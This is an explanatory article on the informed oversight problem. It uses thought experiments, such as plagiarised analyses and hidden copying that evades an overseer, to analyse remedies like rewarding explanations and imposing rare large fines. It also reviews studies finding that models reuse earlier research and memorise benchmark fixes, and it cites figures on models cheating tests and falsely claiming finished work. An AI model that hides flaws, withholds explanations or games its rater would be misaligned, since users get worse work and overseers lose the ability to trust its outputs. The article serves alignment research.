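# Thought experiments about flaws an overseer cannot detect in AI outputs

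## How an overseer's approval becomes an agent's reward

The informed oversight problem concerns AI systems that learn from approval. A developer who cannot write down a formula for good work has someone rate the system's outputs, and training then makes highly rated outputs more likely. If the system knows something about its output that the rater does not, the output with the best rating may not be the best output. A solution would be a way of setting the reward so that the system does its best even when it knows more than the rater.

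Chatbot developers use this kind of training under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, describes the steps. People compare a language model's responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training adjusts the first model to score well with the second. Much of the method's appeal is that rating an answer is somewhat faster and cheaper than writing one. But the rater has to be able to tell a good answer from a bad one. Shah and colleagues give the example of a person trying to judge a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, where being able to see the whole board hardly helps.

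Paul Christiano, later the first author of the 2017 paper behind RLHF, described the problem in two 2016 blog posts, *Adequate oversight* in February and *The informed oversight problem* in March. Also in March, jessicat (2016) gave a compact formal version in *Informed oversight*, with examples from puzzles and cryptography. That page appeared on Arbital, a site for explanatory articles, and a copy is now on the forum LessWrong. Later that year, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, made informed oversight one of eight topics in its research agenda *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016). The agenda used the examples of a plagiarised novel and cat pictures containing hidden messages. It also distinguished informed oversight from "scalable oversight", a related problem in which feedback costs too much to collect.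 In informed oversight, feedback may be cheap, but the system is complex and may deceive the overseer. Christiano later added a note to his March post saying that the problem no longer seemed to him the most serious one.

### The game

Christiano's simplified model has two players. An agent, A, receives an input x, such as a request for a plan, and produces an output y. An overseer, B, gives the pair a score, B(x, y), which is A's reward. U is how good the output actually is by the user's standards. No one can observe U directly, so B estimates it, and training drives A towards outputs with a high B(x, y), whatever their U.

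The game assumes that B is aligned with the user, meaning that it tries to score outputs by U and has no aims of its own. It also assumes that B is more capable than A, so any remaining problem must have a cause other than B's motives or a lack of ability relative to A. Christiano also had a practical reason for assuming that B is more capable. In his wider plan, a person working with many copies of an earlier agent would train the next agent, so each new agent would face a judge stronger than itself. Taylor and colleagues identify the same idea, that a smarter agent with time to deliberate can adequately oversee a simpler one, as a key assumption of training by approval, but they go on to doubt it.

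### Why a better-informed overseer looks safe

Suppose B knows everything A knows, and perhaps more, and scores y at the value it expects y to have. A cannot be sure of the score, since B may know things that A does not, but A's expectation of the score equals A's expectation of U.

Suppose A proposes a plan and gives it a 70% chance of success. Let U be 1 if the plan succeeds and 0 if it fails, and suppose B knows the outcome when it gives the score. A then expects a score of 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.7. If A finds another plan with an 80% chance of success, its expected score for that plan is 0.8, so it switches, as the user would want.

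B does not need to know the outcome for this to work. Say that B only runs a better test than A can run, and that A thinks the test equally likely to come out well or badly. After a good result B would put the plan's chances at 90%, after a bad one at 50%. A's expected score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5, which is 0.7 again. Probability theorists know the general rule as the law of iterated expectations:

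$$\mathbb{E}_A[B(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_A\big[\mathbb{E}_B[U(x,y)]\big] = \mathbb{E}_A[U(x,y)]$$

The left-hand equality holds because B scores honestly. The right-hand one requires that B have all of A's information and that both reason from the same starting beliefs. A's best guess at what B, the better-informed judge, will think is then the same as A's best guess at the truth, so A gains nothing on average by bluffing.

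jessicat states the condition in a weaker form that does the same job. B's score has to be an "efficient estimate" of U relative to A, which means that A cannot predict in which direction the score will err. B may be wrong quite often. A share price can be wrong too, and a trader who has no idea whether it is too high or too low still makes no money from the error.

### Where the argument breaks

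The argument needs B to know what A knows, and being more capable than A does not guarantee that. In *Adequate oversight*, Christiano argues that A gains knowledge B lacks while searching for an output. A thinks about particular outputs and finds facts about them that B has not found, because B was not thinking about those outputs. A then picks one of the outputs it has studied, so B is likely to receive one that A knows an unusual amount about.

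Chess offers a rough analogy. A club player who chooses a position and studies it for a week may know things about it that a grandmaster will miss in five minutes. The grandmaster is still far better at chess, and would show it over a random sample of positions.

An example with invented numbers shows how badly average accuracy can mislead. Suppose there are 1,000 possible plans, of which 100 are sound and 900 have a hidden defect, and B catches 99 of every 100 defects. Nine defective plans get past B. If A submitted a plan at random, B would be wrong less than 1% of the time. But suppose B scores these nine slightly higher than the sound plans, because their projected benefits ignore the defect. An agent that seeks the highest score will submit one of the nine every time, and B will be wrong every time. So jessicat's condition has to hold for each output that A might choose, not just on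 average, and testing B on random samples would not reveal the difference.

What A finds out can cut either way, and the two directions differ a great deal in how much they should worry anyone. Suppose that A has looked into three plans (the numbers are again invented):

| Plan | A's estimate of U | Score A expects from B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain plan | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Clever plan | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Flawed plan | 0.20 | 0.90 |

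With the clever plan, A has found a reason why the output is good, but B will miss it unless A shares it. A has every incentive to do so. If the reason amounts to a short proof (a small piece of evidence that B can check quickly), the score rises to 0.95. If the reason is too long to check, the user misses out on a good plan, but the harm is usually limited to this loss of quality.

With the flawed plan, A has found an output that B will overrate. The plan contains an undetectable flaw, meaning a defect that lowers U but that B cannot find from what it sees with the resources it has. The only explanation worth giving would lower the score, so rewarding A for the score rewards it for withholding that explanation. A submits the flawed plan, and the user gets something worth 0.20 when 0.70 was available. A comment under Arbital's *Informed oversight* makes a similar distinction. For some outputs,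 the agent can justify its answer, and an overseer can easily induce it to do so. For others, there is no short proof that the output is good, only a proof that something is bad, and the commenter asks how to elicit those negative arguments.

Having B give a low score to anything it cannot follow would stop the flawed plan only if B noticed that there was something it had not followed. The rule would also stop the clever plan, along with every action that works for reasons no one has yet worked out, which includes a good deal of competent human behaviour. It is also hard to state, because any real plan has many consequences that B understands and many that it does not.

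A does not have to be a schemer that studies its judge. If a model happens to cut a corner and raters overlook it, the model gets a good score, and training strengthens the habit whether or not the model represents the rater internally. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute apply this idea to AI agents that do safety research. They set deliberate sabotage aside and still expect training on human approval to concentrate an agent's remaining mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

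Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from developers as evidence that current models already err in ways that look good. On coding tasks that no one could complete, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Any claim to have completed an impossible task must be false, so the tester can recognize it as false without understanding the work. Because false claims are so easy to detect in these tests, the figures don't show how often a flaw gets past review on ordinary tasks. Bowkis and colleagues grant that many such errors are relatively easy to catch at present, but they worry about harder tasks.

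### Three things an overseer may lack

"A knows something that B does not" covers several situations, and they call for different remedies.

B may miss a defect because A has seen something B has not, such as a file or an instrument reading. B would spot the defect at once if it saw the same thing. For example, someone guarding a diamond in a vault may have only a camera picture to go by. B needs access to the missing observation, and being cleverer would help little.

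B may instead lack what Christiano calls a "logical fact", which one learns by computing rather than observing. B has all the data the fact follows from but has not done the work to derive it. One example is how a text relates to the many earlier texts it may have copied. Shah and colleagues give the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long. Every page is available, but expert lawyers would need a very long time to confirm that the contract does what their client wants. B therefore needs either more computation or a pointer to the right place. If a second AI system points to a flaw in a few lines, a person can judge those lines quickly.

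Logical facts also explain why the iterated-expectations argument seems so hard to fault. Standard probability theory describes an ideal reasoner who already knows every consequence of what it knows, so anyone who shares its data and reasons as well will share its conclusions. A real overseer can have exactly the same data as A and still know less, because A ran a calculation that the overseer did not.

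B may instead lack the history of the output. An auditor who asks a company for twenty invoices chosen at random cannot tell from the invoices whether someone rolled dice or a clerk avoided the bad ones, because the defect lies in how they were chosen. In jessicat's version, A is supposed to generate strings of bits at random. To catch the fault, B needs process information, meaning knowledge of how A produced the output. jessicat considers letting B see A's thinking, but B would then have to understand something about A's mental architecture, and jessicat would prefer a solution that assumes little about how A works. Nine years later, Shah and colleagues still described interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models, as "quite nascent".

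These kinds overlap. A full log of A's internal computation, for instance, gives B an observation but still leaves B with a lot to compute. The distinction still seems to matter in experiments. In debate, two AI systems point out flaws in each other's answers in front of a weaker judge. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a paper on combining human and AI raters, reports that debate has helped only where the debaters knew something the judge did not. Shah and colleagues report a similar result from 2024 work by Zachary Kenton and others, in which debate without such a gap in information did not significantly outperform asking the weak judge directly. That judge was itself a language model. A method that supplies missing observations may therefore do little for missing computation. The evidence is not strong, though, because Shah and colleagues warn that a weak model may reason too poorly to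 follow the arguments, and so be a bad stand-in for a person facing a stronger system.

### The goal as Google DeepMind states it

Shah and colleagues keep the 2016 name. Their "principle of informed oversight" is that overseers could rule out misalignment if they knew everything the AI "knew" when it produced its outputs and always correctly endorsed those outputs. The knowledge condition is the one that the law of iterated expectations requires. The endorsement condition concerns the quality of B's judgment, which Christiano largely takes for granted in his game.

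Nobody can meet that standard for a whole system, so they aim at one input and one output at a time and call the result amplified oversight. The goal is feedback as good as a human could give if they understood all the reasons behind the output and could reflect without limit on the right decision. With unlimited reflection, this human could work out the computed facts. Because they understood all the reasons, they would also know anything A saw or did before producing the output that affected its choice.

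The word "knew" here covers more than the model can explain. It includes heuristics that training has built into the system, and factors that the model cannot put into words but that researchers could read from its internal activations with a probe, a small predictor trained for the purpose. On this definition, the model knows about the unplanned corner-cutting that worries Bowkis and colleagues. Because the definition is this broad, asking the model may not reveal what it knows. In an example from Shah and colleagues, an overseer asks a system for the main side effects of its plan, and the system either answers honestly or decides to hide them. A decision to hide them would appear in the system's cognition, but only an overseer who could read that cognition would see it.

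The principle does not cover harms that the system does not know about. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that designs a new compound with destructive properties it did not foresee, like ice-nine in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*. They class this as a mistake and leave it to other methods, such as testing and staged deployment. In the game, A's expectations of the score and of U could agree perfectly in such a case, and A would have done its best for U given what it knew.

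## The plagiarised analysis

Christiano's March 2016 post gives an example in which a developer trains A on a large database of critical analyses (essays that examine a book or an argument) and then asks it for a novel one. B can judge the quality of A's analysis, such as whether the argument holds up and the prose is clear. But B cannot tell whether the analysis is novel, because A may have taken it from the database and B does not know where to look.

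B could check for copying easily if it knew the source. If the database holds a million essays and a careful comparison takes ten minutes (these numbers, like the others in this example, are invented), B needs about 19 years of continuous reading to rule out copying. If someone gives B the title of the source, B can confirm the copying in ten minutes. B's greater ability helps little here, because only A knows which essay it used.

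Software weakens the simplest version of the example, in which A copies word for word, because a program can search a large archive for matching text in seconds. The example still works if A takes an essay's argument, order and best observations but changes the wording.

### What copying pays

Suppose B gives borrowed work 0.9 when it does not recognise the source, original work 0.6, and work that it catches as copied 0. Borrowed work scores higher because A can pick the best essay in the database, while its own essays are only as good as A can write. If B catches copying with probability p, then copying earns A an average of 0.9 × (1 − p), and it pays whenever

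$$0.9\,(1-p) > 0.6 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < \tfrac{1}{3}$$

An overseer that catches a quarter of all copied essays therefore still trains A to copy.

The share of copies B must catch to make copying a losing strategy depends on how well A writes. It is only about 6% if A's own essays would earn 0.85, but two thirds if they would earn 0.3. Copying therefore benefits a weak writer most. This is a problem because A is weakest early in training and could settle into copying long before it learns to write anything better.

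### A painting, and the record of what A looked at

Christiano later gave a similar example about a painting. To judge whether a painting is original, B may need to know which other pictures inspired it, and the painting itself may not show that. He argued more generally that B may give a very bad decision a high reward if B ignores how the decision was made. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who discussed the example with him, could not see why it mattered whether an AI system can make original art, but the arithmetic is the same even when the stakes are low.

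The painting version also has an easier case and a harder one. If A looks artworks up in a memory outside the network, or uses attention (a mechanism that gives some inputs more weight than others), B can check which artworks A looked at. If A has instead memorised properties of particular artworks in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), there is no record for B to check. Christiano thought that making the information available to B would then take new techniques. He was unsure that any general method existed, and allowed that there might be inherent limits on delegation.

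Both cases can arise with a single language model. If the model searches the web while it writes, it leaves a list of the pages it opened, so B has to compare the analysis with only a few dozen texts instead of a whole database. But the model may also have memorised passages during training, and the list does not cover those.

A model "knows" a passage it has memorised, in the broad sense that Shah and colleagues give the word, but it might retain nothing about where the passage came from. B could then know everything A knows and still have no title to look up.

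### Paying for explanations

The first remedy is to pay A for telling B about its work. A hands in an explanation together with the analysis, and its reward becomes

$$B + \lambda \cdot \text{Info}$$

Info measures how informative the explanation is about the output, and λ is a weight that the developer chooses. An explanation that named the source would tell B where to look for copying, which B does not otherwise know. The hope is that a large enough λ would make it worthwhile for A to name the source, and that B would then score copied work low enough to deter A from copying.

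Suppose A has three options. B scores the openly copied essay 0.2 instead of 0, because a compilation that names its sources is worth a little.

| What A does | B | Info | Reward at λ = 0.5 | Reward at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes original work | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Copies and discloses the sources | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 1.10 |
| Copies and hides the sources | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

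A does best to copy and hide the sources when λ is below 0.875, and to copy and disclose them when λ is above 0.875. No value of λ makes original work the best choice. Original work and hidden copying have the same Info, so λ adds the same amount to both, and hidden copying stays 0.3 ahead however large λ becomes. A large λ favours disclosed copying because it rewards A for having something to disclose, and a writer who does original work has little to disclose.

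William Saunders describes the same two failures in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, which he posted on LessWrong as William_S in May 2017. When a good explanation would lower B's opinion of an action, the agent tends either to choose actions it can explain well, whether or not they are good, or to choose actions that look good and withhold the explanation. A comment under jessicat's page describes actions of the first kind as "optimized to be info-rich".

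The honest writer might be able to say more about its work than the table's Info of 0.1 suggests. If its Info rose above about 0.44 and the other numbers stayed the same, some λ would select original work. At 0.5, for instance, any λ between 0.75 and 1 would do. To raise its Info, the writer would have to describe such things as the interpretations it considered and why it rejected them. But a copier could invent a similar account for the essay it copied, and its Info would rise too unless B could tell a true account from an invented one, which B was poorly able to do to begin with.

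### Splitting the objective

Christiano's alternative is to stop adding the two rewards together. One part of A produces the analysis, and the developer trains it on B's score alone. Another part produces the explanation, and the developer trains it on Info alone. (Later experiments that train language models to confess to misconduct use a similar split.)

If B reads the explanation before scoring the analysis, the split works with the numbers above. The explaining part loses nothing when B's score falls, so it discloses any copying and gets 0.9 instead of 0.1. The writing part can then expect 0.2 for copied work and 0.6 for original work, so it writes its own essay.

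Christiano had doubts about this arrangement, and the example suggests some reasons for them. The writing part would still earn 0.9 for copying if the explaining part failed to explain it, so training will favour forms of copying that are hard to explain, such as blending a sentence's worth of text from each of twenty sources. If both parts share one network, which is the easiest way to give the explaining part information about what the writing part did, training pulls the same weights towards both disclosure and concealment. The explaining part may also have the harder job, because it has to work out how the writing part produced the text, which the writing part doesn't need to understand to copy well.

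Info also has to be measured. Saunders's *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight* sketches an experiment in which an overseer could measure an explanation's value by using it. The agent receives data, such as medical records, and has to produce a censored version from which no one can recover some sensitive fact, such as the patient's sex. The censored version should stay as close to the original as possible. The overseer tries to predict the fact from the censored data, and the agent gets a higher reward when the overseer fails. But the agent also has a second objective, which is to hide the fact in the censored data so that its own decoding network can recover it.

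That decoding network can serve as the explanation. If the agent hands over an exact copy, the overseer can run it and see how much information the agent left in. The agent can add random noise to the copy first, and the amount it adds shows how honest it is. Saunders expected the agent to find an encoding that the agent could read easily but the overseer could not. He proposed this experiment but reported no results. The experiment also depends on the explanation being a program that either predicts the fact or does not, and an essay's account of its own sources is much harder to score.

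### Rare checks and large fines

B could instead try to make copying not worth the risk. In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders starts with an overseer that will almost never catch a copied text and makes the penalty large enough to compensate. He quotes Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that a punishment must grow as it becomes less certain.

In Saunders's version of the plagiarism example, A can draw on a library, of which B can read only a small fraction. B compares A's analysis with a randomly chosen set of books from the library. If the comparison exposes copying, A receives a penalty inversely proportional to the chance of detection. Otherwise A receives its normal score. The scheme assumes that at least one of the sets B might pick would expose the copying, and that A correctly understands how the new reward works.

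Saunders suggests, as one option, giving every subset of the library the same chance of being picked. Taken literally, that would not work if B has limited time, since a random subset contains about half the books, so B has to pick small sets. If the library has 10,000 books and B can read ten, B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the source that A used.

Write p for that chance and f for the fine. Copying then earns A an average of 0.9 × (1 − p) − p × f, and original work beats it when

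$$f > \frac{0.9\,(1-p) - 0.6}{p}$$

At p = 0.001, the fine has to exceed about 299, or roughly 500 times what A earns for an original essay. Saunders also wants any action that A knows to be forbidden to have an expected reward below zero, so that doing nothing would be better. That takes a fine of about 899.

These fines assume that A copies from a single source. A can make detection far less likely by copying from a few sources at once. If B can spot the copying only with two particular books side by side, the chance of picking both falls to about 1 in 1.1 million, and the fine needed to make original work the better choice rises to about 333,000. With three books, the chance is about 1 in 1.4 billion.

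### Whether A can learn from a fine it never pays

In theory, the scheme works at any detection rate above zero. The main objection, from a commenter in the forum thread on *Improbable Oversight, an Attempt at Informed Oversight*, is that a trained agent learns from the rewards it actually receives. If B picks a revealing set of books less than once in a billion tries, no revealing set will turn up during training, so training will produce the same agent as it would with no fine.

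The commenter gives a formula for how much experience A needs. To estimate the average reward of an action a to within an error ε, A needs about

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R \mid a)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

examples, where the numerator is the variance of the reward R when A takes that action. With the fine at 899 and detection at 1 in 1,000, copying is worth about 0 on average, against 0.6 for original work. But A almost always receives 0.9 for copying and only very occasionally loses 899, so the variance is about 809. To know the average to within 0.3, which is half the gap between copying and original work, A needs about 9,000 scored copies. After its first 1,000 copies there is still a 37% chance that it has never paid a fine, and all that time training has strengthened the habit of copying.

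This gets worse as detection gets rarer, because the fine also has to grow. If the chance of detection is 1 in 1.4 billion, A would need more than 12 billion scored copies. A common way to handle rare but important cases is to show them more often in training and shrink the rewards to match. To do that here, B would need a way to pick books with a reasonable chance of including the sources. The commenter could not see how to construct such a method for plagiarism.

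A defender of the proposal replied that a sufficiently intelligent A never has to experience the fine. If it understands how B sets the reward, it can calculate that copying has a negative expected value. The objector answered that this assumes the agent already cares about the calculated value. A reinforcement learner acquires whatever it cares about through training, so the large punishments have to occur at some point in training. The defender's reply is somewhat more plausible for a present-day language model, which can read a description of the fine, than for an agent that learns only by trial and error. But whether the model acts on the description still depends on what earlier training has taught it to do with such descriptions.

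Another suggestion was to show A prepared examples in which plagiarism receives the proper negative reward. The objector pointed out that A could learn the wrong lesson, that B punishes only plagiarism done the way the examples did it. The examples would then fail to cover methods no one had thought of in advance, which are the ones that most need covering.

The most promising reply built on the objector's concession that the scheme might work if A had more stable estimates of the average reward. The defender proposed an agent that separately predicts B's normal score and whether a given set of books would expose a given text. The agent would simulate many checks before choosing what to write. During training it could also query whether particular books would expose particular texts, and so learn what B forbids without ever being caught. The defender said this sketch still lacked an exact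 specification. The proposal also seems to need queries about the right books. If A queries only random ones, nearly every answer will be no, and A will again have too few informative examples.

More recent research on rare failures in AI systems faces a similar obstacle. Hilton's (2025) talk *Low probability estimation* concerned failures too rare to find by random sampling. He argued that examining a model's internals was a more promising way to estimate their probability than observing its behaviour. His team worked with tiny language models of one to four layers. If B were itself a model, such methods might one day estimate the chance that a random set of books would lead it to a match, without drawing a billion sets, though Hilton presented nothing close to this.

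The defender also suggested raising the detection rate. A sufficiently capable B could monitor which books A opens or read parts of its memory, and use what it found to choose better books to check. The objector thought this mostly brought back the original problem, since B might not understand A's architecture well enough to read its memory. But the objector saw some value in the scheme, because a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching plagiarism is easier to achieve than a 90% chance. That seems about right, since large fines can make up for an overseer seeing only a little of what A did, but help much less if it sees almost nothing.

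### Accidental matches

So far A has known whether it was copying. Saunders also considers a case where A has not had time to read the whole library and might write something suspiciously similar to a book it has not read. A large fine then makes A undesirably cautious.

His example is a choice between analysing Shakespeare and analysing an obscure blog post. So many people have written about Shakespeare that A is more likely to match several books by accident. Suppose B would give the Shakespeare essay 0.6 and the blog essay 0.5. A thinks the Shakespeare essay has a 5% chance of matching three books and the blog essay a 1% chance of matching one. With a fine of 899 and the 1 in 1,000 check, each match lowers A's reward by about 0.9 on average. A's expected reward is then 0.6 − 0.05 × 2.7 = 0.465 for the Shakespeare essay and 0.5 − 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.491 for the blog essay. A therefore writes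 about the blog post, although B would rate the Shakespeare essay higher.

Saunders would prefer A to minimise the probability that it is copying at all, with an adjustable trade-off between that probability and the quality of the work. The number of matching books should not matter, and A should not look for topics where copying is harder to detect, which the simple fine also encourages. If B knew the chance of detecting each piece of copying, it could scale the fine so that the expected fine for copying was always 0.9. The Shakespeare essay would then be worth 0.555, and A would write it. Saunders admits that B will not know this chance. He suggests using a low estimate, which would still deter copying that A knows about and would remove some of the excess caution.

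A commenter in the *Improbable Oversight* thread pointed out that A might do best to plagiarise as obviously as possible, since obvious plagiarism carries the smallest fine. This could happen if A thinks even its original work has a high enough chance of looking like rare plagiarism of some unknown book. The reply was that A would do better still by handing in nothing. An overseer would much rather have an agent that refuses to write or copies blatantly than one that copies undetected. But to get A to work, the overseer would have to lower the fines, and lower fines deter deliberate copying less.

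Another suggestion was to choose a set of obviously acceptable outputs beforehand and penalise A only for work that matched more books than they did. Chance matches would no longer deter A from writing, but the protection would depend on how well the set was chosen.

Saunders also hoped to extend the method beyond plagiarism to any action that some explanation would show to be worse than it first appears. Random pieces of advice would replace the random books. He considers using every string of text up to some large length. Most would be garbage that B could ignore, but he notes that some might persuade B that a perfectly safe action was forbidden. A bad argument against A's work may be harder to dismiss than the wrong book, which B can at least compare with that work.

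### An overseer that remembers

Saunders's 2017 proposal returns to rewarding explanations, but B now remembers every explanation it has received. B uses the earlier explanations to score a new output before reading the one attached to it. Info rewards the new explanation only for what B could not have worked out without it.

In the example, A can copy an essay, disclose the source and collect both rewards in full, 0.9 + 0.9λ, because B scores the essay before it learns of the copying. This works only once, because the next time B recognises the copying, scores the essay 0.2 and gives no reward for the explanation. Original work, which scores 0.6, is then the better choice. Since each output is a separate episode in training, A also has no reason to keep a trick secret for later use.

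How much B gains depends on what it can generalise from each explanation. If A reveals only that it copied a particular essay, B learns about one essay out of a million, and A can earn a reward for revealing each of the other 999,999 in the same way. An explanation such as "I take essays from journals that no one has indexed and reverse the order of their sections" would let B recognise a whole class of copies. Saunders accepts that the method fails for deception that no one can explain in a general way. He also expects training to become harder, because A gets a high reward for each type of explanation only once. A might also be able to carry out a deceptive strategy well before it can explain it, and until then B could not detect that anything was wrong. The method could therefore ensure good behaviour only eventually, and only if all such strategies can be explained.

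### Two meanings of "original"

B's task also depends on what the user meant by asking for a novel analysis. Suppose two agents hand in identical essays, but one copied the essay from a forgotten journal and the other wrote it without ever seeing the journal. B(x, y) depends only on the request and the text, so B has to give both agents the same score.

If the user wanted something that no one had published before, both essays fail and the equal score is correct. Whether a text resembles an earlier one is a logical fact that can be settled from the library alone. If the user wanted A to do its own work, the two essays differ in value, and B needs process information to tell how they differ, because reading more of the library won't help. In practice, a close match is strong evidence of copying, since long texts rarely coincide by chance, but B has to find the match first.

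The *Improbable Oversight* thread contains a proposal for telling the two agents apart. B would draw a location in the record of A's memory as well as a book, and would fine A only if that location showed A plagiarising that book. A would then not be fined for an accidental match. The method requires B to recognise plagiarism in A's memory. Another commenter noted that if B had a reliable record of every book A had consulted, it could simply read those books and would not need random checks or enormous fines.

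On either meaning, B could study the essay indefinitely and find nothing wrong. The argument may be sound and every sentence true. The flaw lies in the essay's history, because someone had already written it or A took it from them.

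## Copied work in real AI output

Language models now write research proposals, software and biology reports, so people have been able to look for real examples of the plagiarised analysis Christiano described. The evidence that models reuse earlier work is fairly good for research proposals and code, but much weaker in a recent dispute over a biological discovery. In each case, people could not tell from the work alone whether the system had copied it.

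### Research proposals

In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues reported that experts rated a language model's research proposals as more novel than people's. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) instead told 13 researchers in natural language processing to presume that a model's proposals were plagiarized and to look for the sources.

The experts examined 50 documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, wrote 36 of them with code that Si's team had released. For each of 12 topics, an expert picked three of the model's five proposals. The other 14 documents were examples that earlier projects had showcased: four proposals from Si's study and ten papers by The AI Scientist, a system that automates machine learning research.

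A score of 5 meant that the proposed method matched one or two earlier papers step for step, and a 4 meant that a large part of it came from two or three earlier papers. Whenever an expert gave a 4 or a 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the supposed source's authors and adjusted the score on their advice.

The source authors confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents (24%), and seven of those were 5s. Another six documents had a 4 or 5 from an expert, but their source authors could not be reached. Including these brings the share to 36%.

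One of Si's showcase proposals used a "resonance graph" to measure how uncertain a language model is. A 2023 paper had used the same technique but called the graph a weighted adjacency matrix. Its authors confirmed the match, which the experts in Si's study had not noticed. Gupta and Pruthi suggest that one might read the rewording as adversarial, as if the model had learned to disguise old work. But a model could also write this way if it had learned the method without its name and then had to present an idea as new.

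### What the instruction to search changes

Both groups of experts could consult the same published literature, but the second group had a reason to search it for copied work. A reviewer rating a proposal's novelty will mostly compare it with the papers that come to mind. Finding the source of a reworded method takes much more work, and a reviewer who does not suspect copying is unlikely to do it.

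How a proposal relates to the literature is a logical fact, in Christiano's sense, and the instruction led the experts to put more effort into deriving it. Once an expert has found the source, it serves as a short proof, because anyone can compare it with the proposal.

The instruction could also lead experts to overstate plagiarism. Gupta and Pruthi told the experts the study's hypothesis, that the proposals contained plagiarism, and asked them to concentrate on strong cases. Gupta and Pruthi acknowledge that this may have biased the scores, and in four cases the source authors lowered a score by two points or more. The emails could reveal only false accusations, though. No one similarly checked the documents that the experts had passed, and Gupta and Pruthi think the true rate of plagiarism is probably higher than 24%.

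There is also a reason why it could be lower. A system copies if the earlier work influenced its output, whether through training or through something it read while writing. If it reaches the same result without that influence, it has rediscovered it. An expert who searches a large literature for the closest match will sometimes find a close one by chance. Suppose there are 20,000 earlier papers in a field, and each has a 1 in 50,000 chance of closely matching a proposal that owes nothing to it (both numbers are invented). The chance of at least one match is then

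$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{50{,}000}\right)^{20{,}000}\approx 33\%$$

Gupta and Pruthi could have measured how often this happens by having experts search for the sources of human proposals under the same instructions. All 50 of their documents came from AI systems, so the study does not show that models copy more than researchers do. Documents scored 5 are better evidence of copying than those scored 4, because a step-for-step match with one or two papers is less likely to be accidental than an overlap with several.

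### Why automatic detectors missed the copies

Gupta and Pruthi also tested whether software could do the experts' job. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write 480 disguised copies of research papers, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet refuses requests to plagiarise. They then asked both models to detect the copying, with different amounts of help.

| What the model had to work with | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
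|---|---|---|
| The copy and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The copy and a search engine for papers | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The copy alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

Both models usually recognised the copying when they were given the source. They did much worse when they had to find it themselves. B has the same difficulty with a database of a million essays. The test did not measure how often the models would mistake an original proposal for a copy, because every document in it was a copy.

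Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar, an academic search system that covers 45 million papers, detected none of the 36 copies that Gupta and Pruthi gave them. For the documents that the source authors had confirmed were copied, OpenScholar listed the right source once and Turnitin never did.

Si's code included a plagiarism check, in which a model searches for similar papers and compares them with the proposal. It discards only about 1% of proposals. All 36 new proposals had passed the check, yet source authors confirmed strong overlap in 7 of them. If those 36 were typical, the check catches at most about one copy in twenty, even though no one had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet to get past it. That would be too few to deter copying in most versions of the plagiarism example. The study supports the claim that a judge can miss copied work, but it doesn't show whether rewards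 from such a judge would teach a model to copy more.

Si's program begins by retrieving papers on the topic and could list those, but not a source that the model remembers only from training. When Gupta and Pruthi asked models to add citations to their proposals, the models typically named a few well-known papers. A rule requiring models to name their sources would therefore probably have produced few of the right ones. GPT-4o's 32.7% in the last row probably overstates its performance, since GPT-4o had written the copies itself.

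### Code that a model may remember

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems, each taken from a bug report or feature request that developers have already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report or request and the code as it stood before the fix, and submits a change. The grader applies the change and runs tests that the model has not seen. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should now pass, while others check that everything else still works. The model gets credit only if all the tests pass.

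The tests check only what the code does, which is the same whether the model worked it out or remembered it. As with the two identical essays, the grader has to give both versions the same score, and more tests would not change that.

Recall is a problem for someone who uses the score to predict how well the model will handle bugs that no one has fixed yet, but a developer who just wants the bug fixed has no reason to mind it.

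OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the original fix, so it could recognise when a model was reciting it. For the strongest examples, another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks.

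Some examples are more convincing than others. Google's Gemini 3 Flash received only a problem's identification number and gave the corrected line of code and its exact position in the file. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 received a hint that a login function should not query the database when the username is missing, and a competent programmer could guess most of the fix from that. But GPT-5.2 also added a check for a missing password, which was in the original fix but not in the hint.

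### When a test rewards memory

OpenAI also found that faulty tests can favour a model that has seen the answer. Its engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently, and judged that 59.4% had serious faults in the tests or the description. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the problem did not specify. In one problem, the task is to make a diagram tool read a certain kind of annotation in Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails.

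As a made-up example, suppose a skilled model fixes this bug correctly nine times out of ten but guesses the name only one time in twenty. It would pass about 4.5% of the time, while a model that remembers the original fix would nearly always pass. Training on rewards from this grader would strengthen recall far more than skill.

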